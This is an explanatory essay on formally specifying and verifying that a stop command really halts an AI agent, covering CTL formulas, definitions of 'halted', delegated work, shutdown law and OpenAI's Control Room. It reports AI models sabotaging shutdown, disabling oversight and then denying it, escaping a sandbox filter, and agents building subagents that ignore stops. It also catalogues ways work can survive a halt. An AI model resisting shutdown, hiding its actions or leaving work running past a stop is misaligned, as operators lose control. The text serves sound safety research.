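# Specifying and checking that a stop command actually halts or redirects an AI system

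## What a shutdown property claims about an AI system

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out a task by using other software. It runs commands, calls outside services, starts other programs and hands parts of the job to other agents. Operators want to be able to stop these agents, and lawmakers have begun to require this ability. The EU AI Act requires that operators be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) takes this phrase as typical of how current law treats halting machines.

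A shutdown property is a precise statement about a stop command, written in a logical notation so that a computer can check it against a description of the system. For example, a property might state that a stop can always still be reached, meaning that whatever the system has done so far, some continuation leads to a state labeled "pressed". A proof of this property shows only that the button can still be pressed. The proof is valid whether the system halts at once when the operator presses the button, halts an hour later, or carries on as before.

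The gap matters in practice because stopping an agent and stopping its work are separate operations. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) describes a case in which an agent starts a program to carry out a test task, and the program keeps running after someone stops the agent. Perez makes a similar point about systems that many parties control at once, where a halt in one place can leave the activity going in another. Work that continues after a stop is not always a malfunction. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that surrounds a language model and executes its actions, lists two options for tools that are running when a stop arrives. The harness can kill them, or it can let background work continue, provided that it informs the model.

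A company's AI purchasing agent might have two parts. A planner, which contains the language model, approves purchase orders and places them in a queue. A separate program, the worker, takes orders from the queue and sends them to suppliers. A proof that an operator can always press the stop button does not show whether more orders will go out after it is pressed.

### World model, specification and verifier

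*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme with three components for proofs about AI systems. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system and its surroundings. The specification is a property, written in terms of the world model, that the system must satisfy. The verifier produces the evidence that the system satisfies the specification, which is a formal proof in the strongest case and a bound on the probability of a violation in weaker cases.

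Any guarantee obtained this way holds relative to the world model. The scheme therefore requires the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. A world model of the purchasing agent that left out the worker would not meet this requirement, but a verifier could still prove mathematically correct theorems about it.

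People are part of the surroundings too, and nobody has an accurate model of a person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling this with nondeterminism. The world model lists the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. The operator of the purchasing agent is an easy case because, at any moment before the press, she may either press the button or leave it alone. A specification about the button has to cover what follows from either choice.

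### States, paths and the operators of CTL

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a notation for statements about branching futures. It goes back to Clarke and Emerson's *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (1982). The definitions below follow Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1986), which also contains a fast algorithm for checking CTL formulas.

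A CTL world model has a finite set of states. A state is a snapshot of everything the model represents, such as "planner on, worker on, one order in the queue, button not pressed". A transition is an arrow from a state to one that can directly follow it. Every state must have at least one outgoing arrow, so a state where nothing further happens has an arrow to itself. Labels are basic facts that are true or false in each state. The label *pressed* is true in states where the operator has ordered a stop and nobody has yet reset the system.

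A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each step follows an arrow. It represents one complete way events might unfold. Since a state can have several outgoing arrows, many paths can start from it. Together they form a tree with the present state at its root, and the logic is named after this computation tree.

CTL formulas describe the tree with two-letter operators. The first letter is A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path". The second is G for "always" or F for "eventually". Three of the combinations matter here:

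- AG p is true in a state if p is true in every state on every path from there. In ordinary words: whatever happens, p holds now and continues to hold.
- EF p is true in a state if at least one path from there contains a state where p is true. In ordinary words: p could still come about.
- AF p is true in a state if every path from there contains a state where p is true. In ordinary words: p is bound to come about, whichever way things go.

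In these formulas, the future includes the present. Gunter (2026), in course notes for the University of Illinois, defines F as "at some point now or in the future". A state labelled *pressed* therefore immediately satisfies both EF pressed and AF pressed.

Operators can be nested. AG EF pressed is true if, from every state the system can reach, some path leads to a press. This formalizes "a stop can always still be reached". AF pressed, by contrast, means that a press is certain to happen eventually. It is false for most systems anyone would want to build, because a well-run company may never have cause to press the button, but AG EF pressed can still be true of them.

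Researchers already write requirements for AI agents in this notation. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models a host agent that splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents and tools. A purchasing agent with a planner and a worker is a small system of this type. The paper defines 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life of a sub-task. The first property on its list is AG(request → AF response), which means that in every reachable state, if a user has made a request, a response follows on every path.

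### Why the property needs branching time

The main alternative to CTL is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It uses the operators G and F without A or E in front. An LTL formula is true or false of a single path, and a system satisfies the formula if all of its paths do. Many engineers prefer LTL because it is simpler to reason about one course of events at a time. However, LTL cannot express "a stop can always still be reached".

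The obvious attempts, F pressed and G F pressed, are both false for a system that runs for years without anyone needing to stop it. F pressed requires a press on every path, and G F pressed requires that at every point on every path, a press is in force or still lies ahead. Proving that no other formula works takes an argument with two small models, which Mike Gordon presents in his Cambridge lecture slides and credits to a textbook by Huth and Ryan.

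The first model, M, has two states. In s0 the system is running and nobody has pressed the button, and in s1 somebody has pressed it. The system can stay in s0 or move to s1, but once in s1 it stays there. The second model, M′, is the same system without the button, so it has only the state s0 and always stays there.

1. M′ has exactly one path, in which the system stays in s0 forever. That path also exists in M, where it represents the case in which nobody ever presses.
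2. Suppose some LTL formula φ captured "a stop can always still be reached". The claim is true of M, so φ would have to be true on every path of M.
3. Then φ would be true on the path that stays in s0 forever, and since this is the only path of M′, the system M′ would satisfy φ as well.
4. But no stop can be reached in M′. So φ does not capture the claim, and no LTL formula does.

*“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) uses the same pair of models to prove that EF P has no linear-time equivalent. *Interval vs. Point Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2017) cites the result for AG EF p as well known. If a system with a working button satisfies an LTL specification, the system without the button satisfies it too. The CTL formula EF pressed distinguishes the two systems, because it is true at s0 in M and false at s0 in M′.

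LTL formulas cannot express "always possibly" claims, but such claims can still be proved for a particular system. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) proves them with linear-time tools by adding an assumption that steers the system towards the desired state. For the button, the assumption would be that the operator eventually presses it. One proof must show that every path satisfying this assumption reaches *pressed*. A second must show that every finite history of the system can continue in a way that satisfies the assumption. Together, the proofs establish that a press remains possible at every point.

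Lamport doubts that engineers can learn much about the system from such a result, though. He argues that they prove things about a mathematical model, which includes the user as well as the machine. A model in which the user could never push a button would be wrong, and a possibility proof serves as a sanity check that catches this mistake. Emerson and Halpern see more use for such statements. They agree that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, but hold that fully specifying a program with real choices in it requires being able to assert that the alternatives exist.

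Which view fits a stop button depends on who controls the button. If it is a wall switch that the AI system cannot affect, Lamport's reading fits, and AG EF pressed tests only whether the modeller remembered to draw the arrow for the press. If instead the button is a page in a company web application where the planner has administrator rights, the model needs an additional state in which the planner has withdrawn the operator's access. No path leads from that state to *pressed*, so AG EF pressed is false, and its failure exposes a real fault in the system. Perez treats this kind of interference as the new feature of agentic AI, because a capable enough system can get around an attempt to halt it. The property is therefore worth proving for such a system, because it protects the operator's access to the button.

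### Three versions of the purchasing agent

In this model, the purchasing agent is *halted* when its planner and worker are both off and its queue is empty. The choice of that label needs a separate defence. The model allows at most one order in the queue and has no reset, so *pressed* stays true once the operator has pressed the button. These simplifications keep the model to five states.

| State | Planner | Worker | Queue | Pressed | Halted |
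|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | on | on | empty | no | no |
| R1 | on | on | one order | no | no |
| W0 | off | on | empty | yes | no |
| W1 | off | on | one order | yes | no |
| H | off | off | empty | yes | yes |

All three versions behave the same way until the operator presses the button. When the planner approves an order, the system moves from R0 to R1. When the worker sends the order, the system returns to R0. The operator can press the button in either state, and the versions differ in what the press does.

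In version A the button stops only the planner. The worker keeps running and sends whatever is in the queue. Once the queue is empty, the worker either exits or renews a standing order, such as a monthly delivery of printer paper, which needs no fresh approval from the planner. If it exits, the system reaches H and stays there. If it renews, the system returns to W1 with another order to send. Nothing in the model forces the worker to exit, so one path alternates between W1 and W0 forever.

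Version B has a stronger button that ends the planner and the worker together and clears the queue, so pressing it puts the system directly in H. But the company also runs a supervisor, a common type of program that restarts other programs when they stop. The supervisor restarts the worker, which renews a standing order, and the system enters W1. Because the stop order is still in force, the stop mechanism ends the worker and clears the queue again, and the supervisor restarts the worker again. The system alternates between H and W1 indefinitely.

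Version C is version B with the restart disabled. After the press, the system reaches H and stays there. Similarly, a coordinated shutdown in Lu's design has to disable any saved instruction, schedule or configuration that could restart the work.

The next table gives the complete set of arrows. In versions B and C some of the five states never occur.

| From | Version A | Version B | Version C |
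|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | R1, W0 | R1, H | R1, H |
| R1 | R0, W1 | R0, H | R0, H |
| W0 | W1, H | never occurs | never occurs |
| W1 | W0 | H | never occurs |
| H | H | W1 | H |

### The same verdict on all three

The procedure of Clarke and colleagues checks a formula from the inside out, and for EF it works backwards. To check AG EF pressed in version A, it first marks every state labelled *pressed*, which are W0, W1 and H. It then marks every state that has an arrow into a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no new states. R0 has an arrow to W0 and R1 has an arrow to W1, so both are marked. All five states therefore satisfy EF pressed. AG requires this of every reachable state, so AG EF pressed holds in version A.

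In version B the starting marks are on W1 and H, and in version C only on H. R0 and R1 have arrows to H in both versions, so again every reachable state ends up marked. AG EF pressed is true in versions A, B and C.

The computation is trivial at this size. It also scales reasonably well, since its running time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the total number of states and arrows. In 1986 Clarke and colleagues could check machines with several hundred states in seconds, so running time is no reason to settle for a weak formula.

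A state labeled *pressed* satisfies EF pressed because the present counts as part of the future. In a model without a reset, every state after the press keeps that label, so nothing that happens after the press can make AG EF pressed false. Its truth depends only on whether each state before the press has a route to a press. The three versions share the same two earlier states, and each version has an arrow for the press from both, so AG EF pressed is true in all three. It would also be true of a version in which the button only lights a lamp on the operator's desk.

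Someone could choose this formula in good faith, because "It must always be possible to shut the system down" is natural wording for a requirement, and "always possible" translates neatly into AG EF. In a note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport complains that people using loose everyday language say something might happen when they mean that it must. His example is a cash machine. People will agree that it should be possible for a customer to withdraw money, but it is also possible to get money out without an account if a medium-sized meteorite hits the machine. The real requirement is that a customer who presses the right buttons receives the money.

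Some evidence suggests that work on AI agents most often goes wrong in the step from English to a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents based on language models, and calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That figure is weak evidence here, because the planning language is not CTL, the translators were not human engineers, and the review gives seven of its nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty. The purchasing agent is a small example of the same problem. AG EF pressed is well formed and a verifier can prove it, but it gives the same result for version A, where orders may go out indefinitely after the press, as for version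 C, where none do. A formula that distinguishes the two versions has to mention *halted* as well as *pressed*.

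## Defining what counts as halted

In verification, *halted* is only a label that the modeller assigns to certain states. The same system can pass or fail depending on which states the modeller chooses.

In version A of the purchasing agent, the button stops only the planner. If the modeller marks every state in which the planner is off (W0, W1 and H) as halted, AF halted is true from the moment of any press, because a press leads straight to W0 or W1. The verifier then reports that every stop order leads to a halt. The modeller could instead keep the same arrows but mark only H, where the worker is also off and the queue is empty. Because the worker can renew standing orders forever, one path after the press never reaches H. AF halted is then false in both W0 and W1, and the verifier reports a failure.

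### Seven candidate definitions

A stop command takes effect in stages, from its arrival to the end of the last harm the agent caused, and a modeller could define *halted* as reaching any one of them. The table lists seven possible definitions, from weakest to strongest, using the purchasing agent as the example.

| Definition | Variables the world model needs | How an operator could observe it | What can still go on |
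|---|---|---|---|
| Order received | Arrival of the order; identity of the sender | Log of the program that takes stop orders | Everything |
| Order acknowledged | The same, plus a reply | The reply itself | Everything |
| No further model output | Permission to obtain output, for each language model the system can call | Refused requests in the model servers' logs | The planner's own program, the worker, orders in the queue |
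| Processes ended | On or off, for each program that belongs to the system | The operating system's list of running programs | The worker, and any job on another machine |
| Delegated work ended | On or off, for each subagent, program, remote job and scheduled task | An inventory of delegated work, with a check on every machine and service involved | A payment that the bank already holds |
| No pending commitments | Each action that the system has ordered and that has yet to take effect | Records of the bank, the suppliers and other outside parties | Consequences of actions that have taken effect |
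| Harmful effects ceased | The affected parts of the outside world; a standard of harm | Investigation, case by case | Harmless consequences, such as surplus paper in a storeroom |

A system can meet a stronger definition of "halted" without meeting the weaker ones. Cutting the power ends the planner's process without any acknowledgement, and harm can cease while an agent is still running. A modeller who wants the stronger definitions to imply the weaker ones has to add the weaker conditions to them. For example, "delegated work ended" would also require that the system's own processes have ended and that it can get no more model output. Acknowledgement should not be one of these conditions, because a stop that works without the system's cooperation is no worse without a reply.

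Receipt of a stop command is little evidence that an AI system has halted. Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. The situations were artificial, and Perez cautions that such trials do not show how common the behavior is. Systems can also obey a stop command from someone with no authority to give it, which is why the table requires the sender's identity. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's.

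The value of an acknowledgement depends on its source. If the language model writes it, the reply is just more model output, and Perez points to experiments in which models disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it. A reply from a separate stop program is harder for the model to fake, but it shows only that the order arrived. These two labels are mainly useful for finding faults. Engineers should check the connection if an order never arrived, and the stop mechanism if it arrived but nothing happened.

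The condition "no further model output" is hard to specify because it covers future output. An agent waiting for a web page to load produces no output, so a label meaning "the model is silent now" would be true many times in an ordinary working day. The world model therefore needs a permission variable that records whether the system can still obtain output on request. It needs one for every source of output, because a planner that has lost access to one provider's model may be able to call another's.

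"Processes ended" is probably what most people mean when they say that a program has stopped. Its meaning depends on where the modeller draws the system's boundary. In Lu's case, the label would be true of the agent even though its test program was still running. The purchasing agent's worker is also a separate program, acting on the planner's instructions, so it counts as delegated work. "Processes ended" is therefore true in W0, W1 and H, and version A passes. "Delegated work ended" is true only in H, so version A fails under that definition. The stricter definition catches the fault, but it requires a complete list of delegated work, which is often hard to compile.

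Pending commitments raise a subtler problem, because the five-state model has a variable for the queue but none for anything beyond it. Once the worker has sent an order, the company's bank may hold a payment dated for Friday, and the money will leave the account even if the planner and worker are both off and the queue is empty. A modeller can add a variable for the payment, which splits H into a state with a payment due and a state without one, and mark only the second as *halted*.

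The system can move from the first of these states to the second either because someone cancels the payment or because the bank pays it on Friday. Nothing is pending afterwards in either case, so a proof that every press leads to *halted* would succeed even if every payment went out after the stop. The same thing happens in version A, where the worker empties the queue by sending the order. State labels don't record how the system reached a state, so to rule out these late actions the modeller needs another variable that becomes true if any order or payment takes effect after the press, and a separate requirement that it stay false.

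The definition "harmful effects ceased" comes closest to what the public wants from a stop. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent leaves the plants down, and capacity returns only over days. Under this definition, the agent would not count as halted until the water was back. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investor's holdings, and unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. That agent might never count as halted, even if the stop button worked well.

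### Carey and Everitt's shutdown variable

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a definition close to "delegated work ended". Their model is a chain of five variables, each of which can influence the next. D1 is the AI system's early decisions, such as whether to create other agents. H is the human's request, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. D2 is the system's decision whether to obey. S records whether the AI system "and any subagents" have shut down, and S = 0 means they have. U measures how good the outcome is for the human.

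Separating the system's decision (D2) from whether it shuts down (S) lets the model represent a system that decides to obey but cannot shut down, because its earlier decisions created subagents that ignore the order. The model can also represent a human pulling the plug, which makes S = 0 whatever the system decides.

Carey and Everitt call a system obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

If an outside intervention sets the human's request to "shut down", written do(H = 0), then shutdown must follow with probability 1. This condition has to hold even if the human would never have made that request unprompted. A weaker version requires only that a request and a failure to shut down never occur together, so a system could meet it by talking its operator out of ever making the request.

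If the worker in version A counts as a subagent, the planner's compliance makes D2 = 0, but S = 0 also requires the worker to exit. If there is any chance that the worker runs forever, the probability that S = 0 is below 1 and the agent is not obedient. A modeller who defined shutdown as D2 = 0 would have certified the agent as obedient.

The choice also matters when Carey and Everitt compare methods for designing agents that accept shutdown. One method, utility indifference, adjusts an agent's reward so that the agent has no reason to seek or avoid a shutdown request. However, the agent does not prepare for such a request and may create subagents that will not shut down. Carey and Everitt can detect this flaw because S includes subagents.

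Carey and Everitt leave harm out of S and cover it with a separate condition, caution. A system is cautious if shutting it down would, on average, leave the human no worse off than under a neutral baseline. They call caution value-laden because it depends on what the human really wants, and say that obedience is not value-laden. This is a good reason to keep harm out of the label *halted* too, because engineers can check whether a worker is running even when they disagree about whether its orders did damage.

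Carey and Everitt acknowledge that researchers have given little attention to defining shutdown. Pulling the plug works for simple systems, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and useless for one that has outsourced its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, the agent would cease to influence the world and responsibly return control to the user. That ideal goes further than S because it also rules out Friday's payment, which influences the world but is not a subagent.

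### Definitions in law

Few laws define a halt. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. The wording in laws and in failed or pending bills falls at several points in the table.

The stop-button provision of the EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e), also requires that the procedure let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez observes that such provisions do not define a safe state. A system can meet even a strong definition among the seven without being safe. For example, the stop mechanism might end the worker just after it has sent an order but before it has recorded doing so. Nothing is running, but the worker will send the same order again when the company restarts it. A world model for Article 14 therefore needs separate labels for *halted* and *safe*, and a specification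 that requires both together.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping a covered model, its training and all derivatives that the developer controls. This definition covers many copies of a model, but it lists only models and training runs. The purchasing agent's worker is an ordinary program with no model inside, so a full shutdown could leave it sending orders. The definition also excludes copies that the developer does not control. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

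The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce output), terminate access, suspend an identified pattern of use, and shut a system down. Stopping inference corresponds to "no further model output". Suspending one pattern of use is weaker, since the system keeps running for other uses. Under this bill, saying that a developer can stop the system would be incomplete without specifying which of the four capabilities is meant.

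Another failed Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, concerned companion chatbots. After a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from generating conversation until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. This too is "no further model output", and it seems the right choice for a chatbot that only converses, because the danger to the user comes from what it writes. The purchasing agent acts through orders and payments, which can continue after the model stops producing output.

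### Why a stop in one place leaves work elsewhere

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each site where someone can halt it. Perez starts from the difference between a model and the program that runs it. To send an email, a model can only emit a request, and a program with access to an account sends the message. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures work on it whatever the model produces. Someone can revoke its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use a service), close its account or cut its connection.

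Different parties control these measures. Perez divides the power to stop a system among the developer, the company that deploys it and the operator of the infrastructure, each of which can stop only part of it. In the purchasing agent's case, four parties could each truthfully report that they had stopped the agent while some of its activity continued. The firm that supplies the language model can refuse the planner's requests, which ends approvals, but the worker keeps sending what is in the queue. The purchasing company can end both programs on its own servers, but this doesn't stop the payment at the bank. A supplier can revoke the worker's credentials, but the worker will keep ordering from other suppliers. If the bank blocks the account, the orders still go out and the company owes money for them.

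Cutting a program's connection also differs from ending its process. A disconnected program can still run, and it can pick up where it left off if the connection comes back. Ending the process prevents this but leaves the program's credentials valid, so a restarted copy could use them. Neither measure recalls anything the program has already sent. Perez writes that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

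The world model needs an on/off variable for each part of the system that someone can stop separately. If one variable covers the whole system, a stop at one site will look like a stop everywhere.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a stop mechanism that, by design, meets one of the narrower definitions of "halted". *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in the company's research infrastructure that gets output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system cuts off the job's model output within 35 seconds.

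The mechanism described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) consists of the research job, the inference engine that runs the model, and the Control Room service.

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's program asks Control Room for an identifier.
2. The program sends this identifier with every request for model output.
3. Before answering, the inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
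4. After a stop order, Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its further requests.

If a job uses several models on several engines, the refusal applies to all of them, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engines refuse every request.

These steps do not end the job's own program. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the program may keep running after it loses its permission. Control Room therefore meets "no further model output" but does not by itself meet "processes ended". The program could still write files or finish a command the model issued before the stop. If it had started a second job with its own identifier, that job would presumably keep its permission until someone stopped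 it too.

Strictly, the label means "no further output from the engines that Control Room covers", a qualification suggested by an incident in September 2026. According to Diario TI, an agent in training exploited a weakness in the filtering of its isolated environment and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, there was confusion about whether it should have, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Control Room gives the monitor a direct way to stop such a run, but it controls only OpenAI's own engines. A program that was still running and still had a route to an outside chatbot could keep getting output from it. OpenAI sweeps its infrastructure for engines launched outside the system, but the isolated environment has to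 close routes to other companies' models.

OpenAI chose the inference layer because all research inference goes through a small number of fairly uniform code paths. Individual researchers and teams write the programs for their own jobs and change them often, so a stop that relied on those programs would have to work in every one of them, including the broken ones. A check at the inference layer works whether or not the job carries out a shutdown instruction, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* also points out.

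The same choice would make a formal proof much easier. The world model would need to include the permission record, the engines and the check between them. It could treat the job's program as nondeterministic, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for people. A proof of "no further model output" would then hold for every program a researcher might write, provided no request can bypass the check. No one has published such a proof for Control Room. Public knowledge of the design comes from OpenAI's own description, and CIOL notes that the company has released neither independent performance results nor figures on how often it has used the system to end jobs.

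An AI agent that loses model output cannot make new decisions, so anything that continues is ordinary software carrying out decisions the model made earlier. How much damage that software can do depends on what it was already doing. In version A of the purchasing agent, the worker can renew standing orders without the planner, so cutting the planner off from model output would not fix the central fault.

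### How much to put into the label

The case for a narrow definition of "halted" is mostly practical. A world model with n independent yes/no variables can have up to 2^n states, so thirty delegated tasks, each either on or off, allow more than a billion combinations. Checking takes longer as the number of states grows. Verifiers have ways to cope with large models, but the modeller also has to get every variable right. One team can inspect an inference engine's permission check, but a "halted" label that depends on a bank's payment system requires a correct description of someone else's software.

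A very broad definition can also make the specification useless. If *halted* requires that all harm has ceased, a stop that works perfectly will fail whenever the agent has already done something irreversible. The verifier would then reject good and bad mechanisms alike.

Narrow definitions have the opposite problem. The proof succeeds even though orders keep going out indefinitely, as in version A. This failure is worse because people who rely on the proof have no reason to look further, whereas a failed proof would at least lead someone to ask why.

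For the purchasing agent, *halted* is best defined to mean that the system and all its delegated work have stopped and no commitments are pending. Of the seven definitions, this is the strongest that requires no judgement about harm. An operator can look up whether each part holds, though sometimes only in another company's records. The weaker definitions are still worth keeping as separate labels because they help locate faults. If the verifier can prove that model output ceases after every press but cannot prove *halted*, the engineers know to look for the fault in the worker or the queue.

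The five-state model satisfies this definition only because it treats an order as complete once the worker has sent it, as if the supplier charged the company immediately. The queue therefore holds all outstanding commitments. If the company paid its suppliers at the end of the month, the model would need the extra variable for payments, and state H would not count as halted while a payment was due.

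## Listing the work that can continue after a stop

*Halted* covers all delegated work, so the modeller needs to know what that work is. This is easy in the five-state model, because the planner delegates only to the worker. Suppose the company now lets its purchasing agent's planner launch a subagent to research prices, send jobs to a cloud provider, schedule tasks and leave notes for other agents in the office. The table lists seven things that could remain after someone stops the planner.

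| What remains | Example | Variable the model needs | Action that ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent | A price researcher with its own access to a language model | Running or not | Stop signal, then ending its process |
| Child program | The worker | Running or not | Ending the process |
| Remote job | A catalogue comparison on a cloud provider's machine | Submitted, running or ended | Cancellation at the provider |
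| Scheduled task | A stock check every Monday at 6 a.m. | Entry present or removed; running or not | Removing the entry and ending any run in progress |
| Saved instruction | A note in a shared folder: "reorder toner when fewer than five cartridges are left" | Readable or not; for each reader, acting on it or not | Removing the note and cancelling work based on it |
| Valid credential | A key for a supplier's ordering system | Valid or revoked | Revocation by whoever issued it |
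| Silence trigger | A backup buyer that starts if the planner sends no signal for a minute | Armed, fired or disarmed | Disarming it before the planner stops |

A subagent has its own program and its own access to a language model, so it can keep running after the agent that launched it stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisational boundaries, describes a case in which someone terminates a supervisor agent and its subagents continue with nobody overseeing them. The framework recommends that an interrupt to a parent agent also reach its subagents. *Sema Code* (2026) presents a runtime for coding agents in which shared abort signals let a user interrupt the whole tree of agents at any point. A subagent on another company's platform would not receive such a signal unless that platform passed it on.

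On Linux, ending a program does not by default end the child programs it started. The operating system assigns them a new parent, and they keep running. Once a cloud provider has accepted a remote job, the job can run to the end on the provider's machine even if the agent that sent it no longer exists.

Between runs, a scheduled task is only an entry in a file. An operator who looks at the list of running programs on Sunday will not see Monday's stock check, so the model needs a variable for the entry. Saved instructions are also easy to miss. Lu groups them with shared memory and modified configurations, all of which can affect other agents and programs after the original run has ended. If another agent has already acted on the toner note, the operator may need to stop that work as well as delete the note.

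Any program still running after a stop can use the credentials it holds, so deleting the planner's copy of a key does not help if the worker has another copy. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket advises revoking the key on the provider's platform. Greene also recommends a separate key for each agent, so that a company can tell which agent is running up charges. Separate keys also let the company revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others. Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight adds that an agent with an identity in Microsoft's Entra system may have access to Google Cloud through a setting there that trusts Entra's tokens, and that someone has to remove that setting too.

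Revoking a credential takes effect only when a service next checks it. If the supplier's system checks credentials only at login, the worker could log in on Monday and keep ordering through the open session after the company revokes the worker's credential on Tuesday. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action.

With a silence trigger, the stop itself sets off new work. Lu's example is a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Such a program isn't necessarily malicious, since companies use similar arrangements to keep services running when a machine fails. The supervisor in version B of the purchasing agent works in much the same way, restarting the worker when the worker stops.

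### Delegated work as a set

Helpers can have helpers of their own, so a list of what the planner started is not enough. Let r be the root agent, which here is the planner. Delegated work is the smallest set D that meets two conditions:

- r is in D.
- If x is in D, and x started or instructed y, then y is in D.

The construction of D starts with r. Each round adds everything that the items already in D started or instructed, until there is nothing left to add. For the purchasing agent, the first round adds the worker, the price researcher, the Monday stock check, the backup buyer and the toner order that another agent placed because of the planner's note. If the price researcher submitted the catalogue comparison, the second round adds that job.

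The word "smallest" excludes unrelated work. The set of all programs in the company also meets both conditions, but a halt defined over that set would require stopping the payroll system. The word "instructed" includes work by agents that the planner never started. The office agent that read the toner note has other duties, so only its toner task should belong to D. A supplier's staff also act on the planner's orders, but they are outside D because the company cannot switch them off, so the model treats what they have agreed to deliver as a pending commitment.

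A task must stay in D after it ends. If the price researcher finishes and the model no longer records what the researcher started, the catalogue comparison loses its link to the planner and drops out of D while it is still running. Each task therefore needs a membership variable that becomes true when the task joins D and stays true until an operator resets the system.

The modeller can now define the label over D:

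halted = (for every x in D, ended(x)) and (for every commitment c made by a member of D, not pending(c))

For a scheduled task, *ended* means that the entry is gone and no run is in progress. For a silence trigger, it means that someone has disarmed the trigger and anything it started has ended. Keys and notes are not work, so the formula leaves them out, and a state can be *halted* while the supplier's key is still valid. The model still needs variables for them, because a program with a valid key, or an agent that later reads the note, can move the system from a halted state back to one in which orders go out.

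### Subagents that the agent builds itself

An agent may write some members of D itself, and whether they respond to a stop signal then depends on how it wrote them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each outcome. The paper sets out five requirements for a function that gives the agent the right incentives. One is that the function must give the agent a reason to construct subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.

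Soares and colleagues then prove that a version of utility indifference, one of the methods that Carey and Everitt later compared, fails this requirement. The method starts from two utility functions. U_N scores the agent's normal task, and U_S scores how well it shuts down. The agent first takes an action a, such as writing a new program. If nobody then presses the button, its score is U_N. If somebody does, its score is U_S + f(a), where f is a correction:

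f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

E stands for expected value. The correction gives the agent the same expected score with and without a press, so the agent is indifferent between the two. But it also cancels U_S out of the agent's choice of a.

Suppose the planner is about to write a new worker. A worker without a stop function is worth 1,000 points of U_N, and one with a stop function is worth 999, because it takes slightly longer to write. After a press, U_S is 0 for the worker that ignores the stop and 1,000,000 for the worker that obeys it. The corrections are 1,000 and −999,001. Adding them to U_S gives 1,000 for the worker that ignores the stop and 999 for the one that obeys, the same scores as without a press, so the planner writes the worker that ignores the stop. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the saving and however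 large the loss in U_S. In their example, the agent writes the software that controls the heavy machinery on a construction project.

They also reject the obvious fix of penalizing an agent for building other agents without shutdown buttons, because the agent would still have a reason to search for designs that the penalty's wording does not cover. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs does not work either, because it might use vast resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

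The proof concerns an idealised agent in a model with three time steps, and agents built on language models do not maximise an explicit utility function. But these agents write and launch programs, so they can leave a stop function out of a program, even if only by oversight. Soares and colleagues note that it is straightforward to program simple agents to shut down. If the operating system can end any program in D, a worker without a stop function is no harder to stop than one that has it.

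### Pending commitments

Each commitment needs a variable with four values: *queued*, *sent*, *completed* and *cancelled*. A queued order is still in the company's own system, so the stop mechanism can delete it. After the worker sends the order, cancelling it depends on the supplier, and a cancellation request may arrive too late. The model should have transitions from *sent* to both *cancelled* and *completed* so that the verifier checks both outcomes. The label pending(c) is true while commitment *c* is queued or sent.

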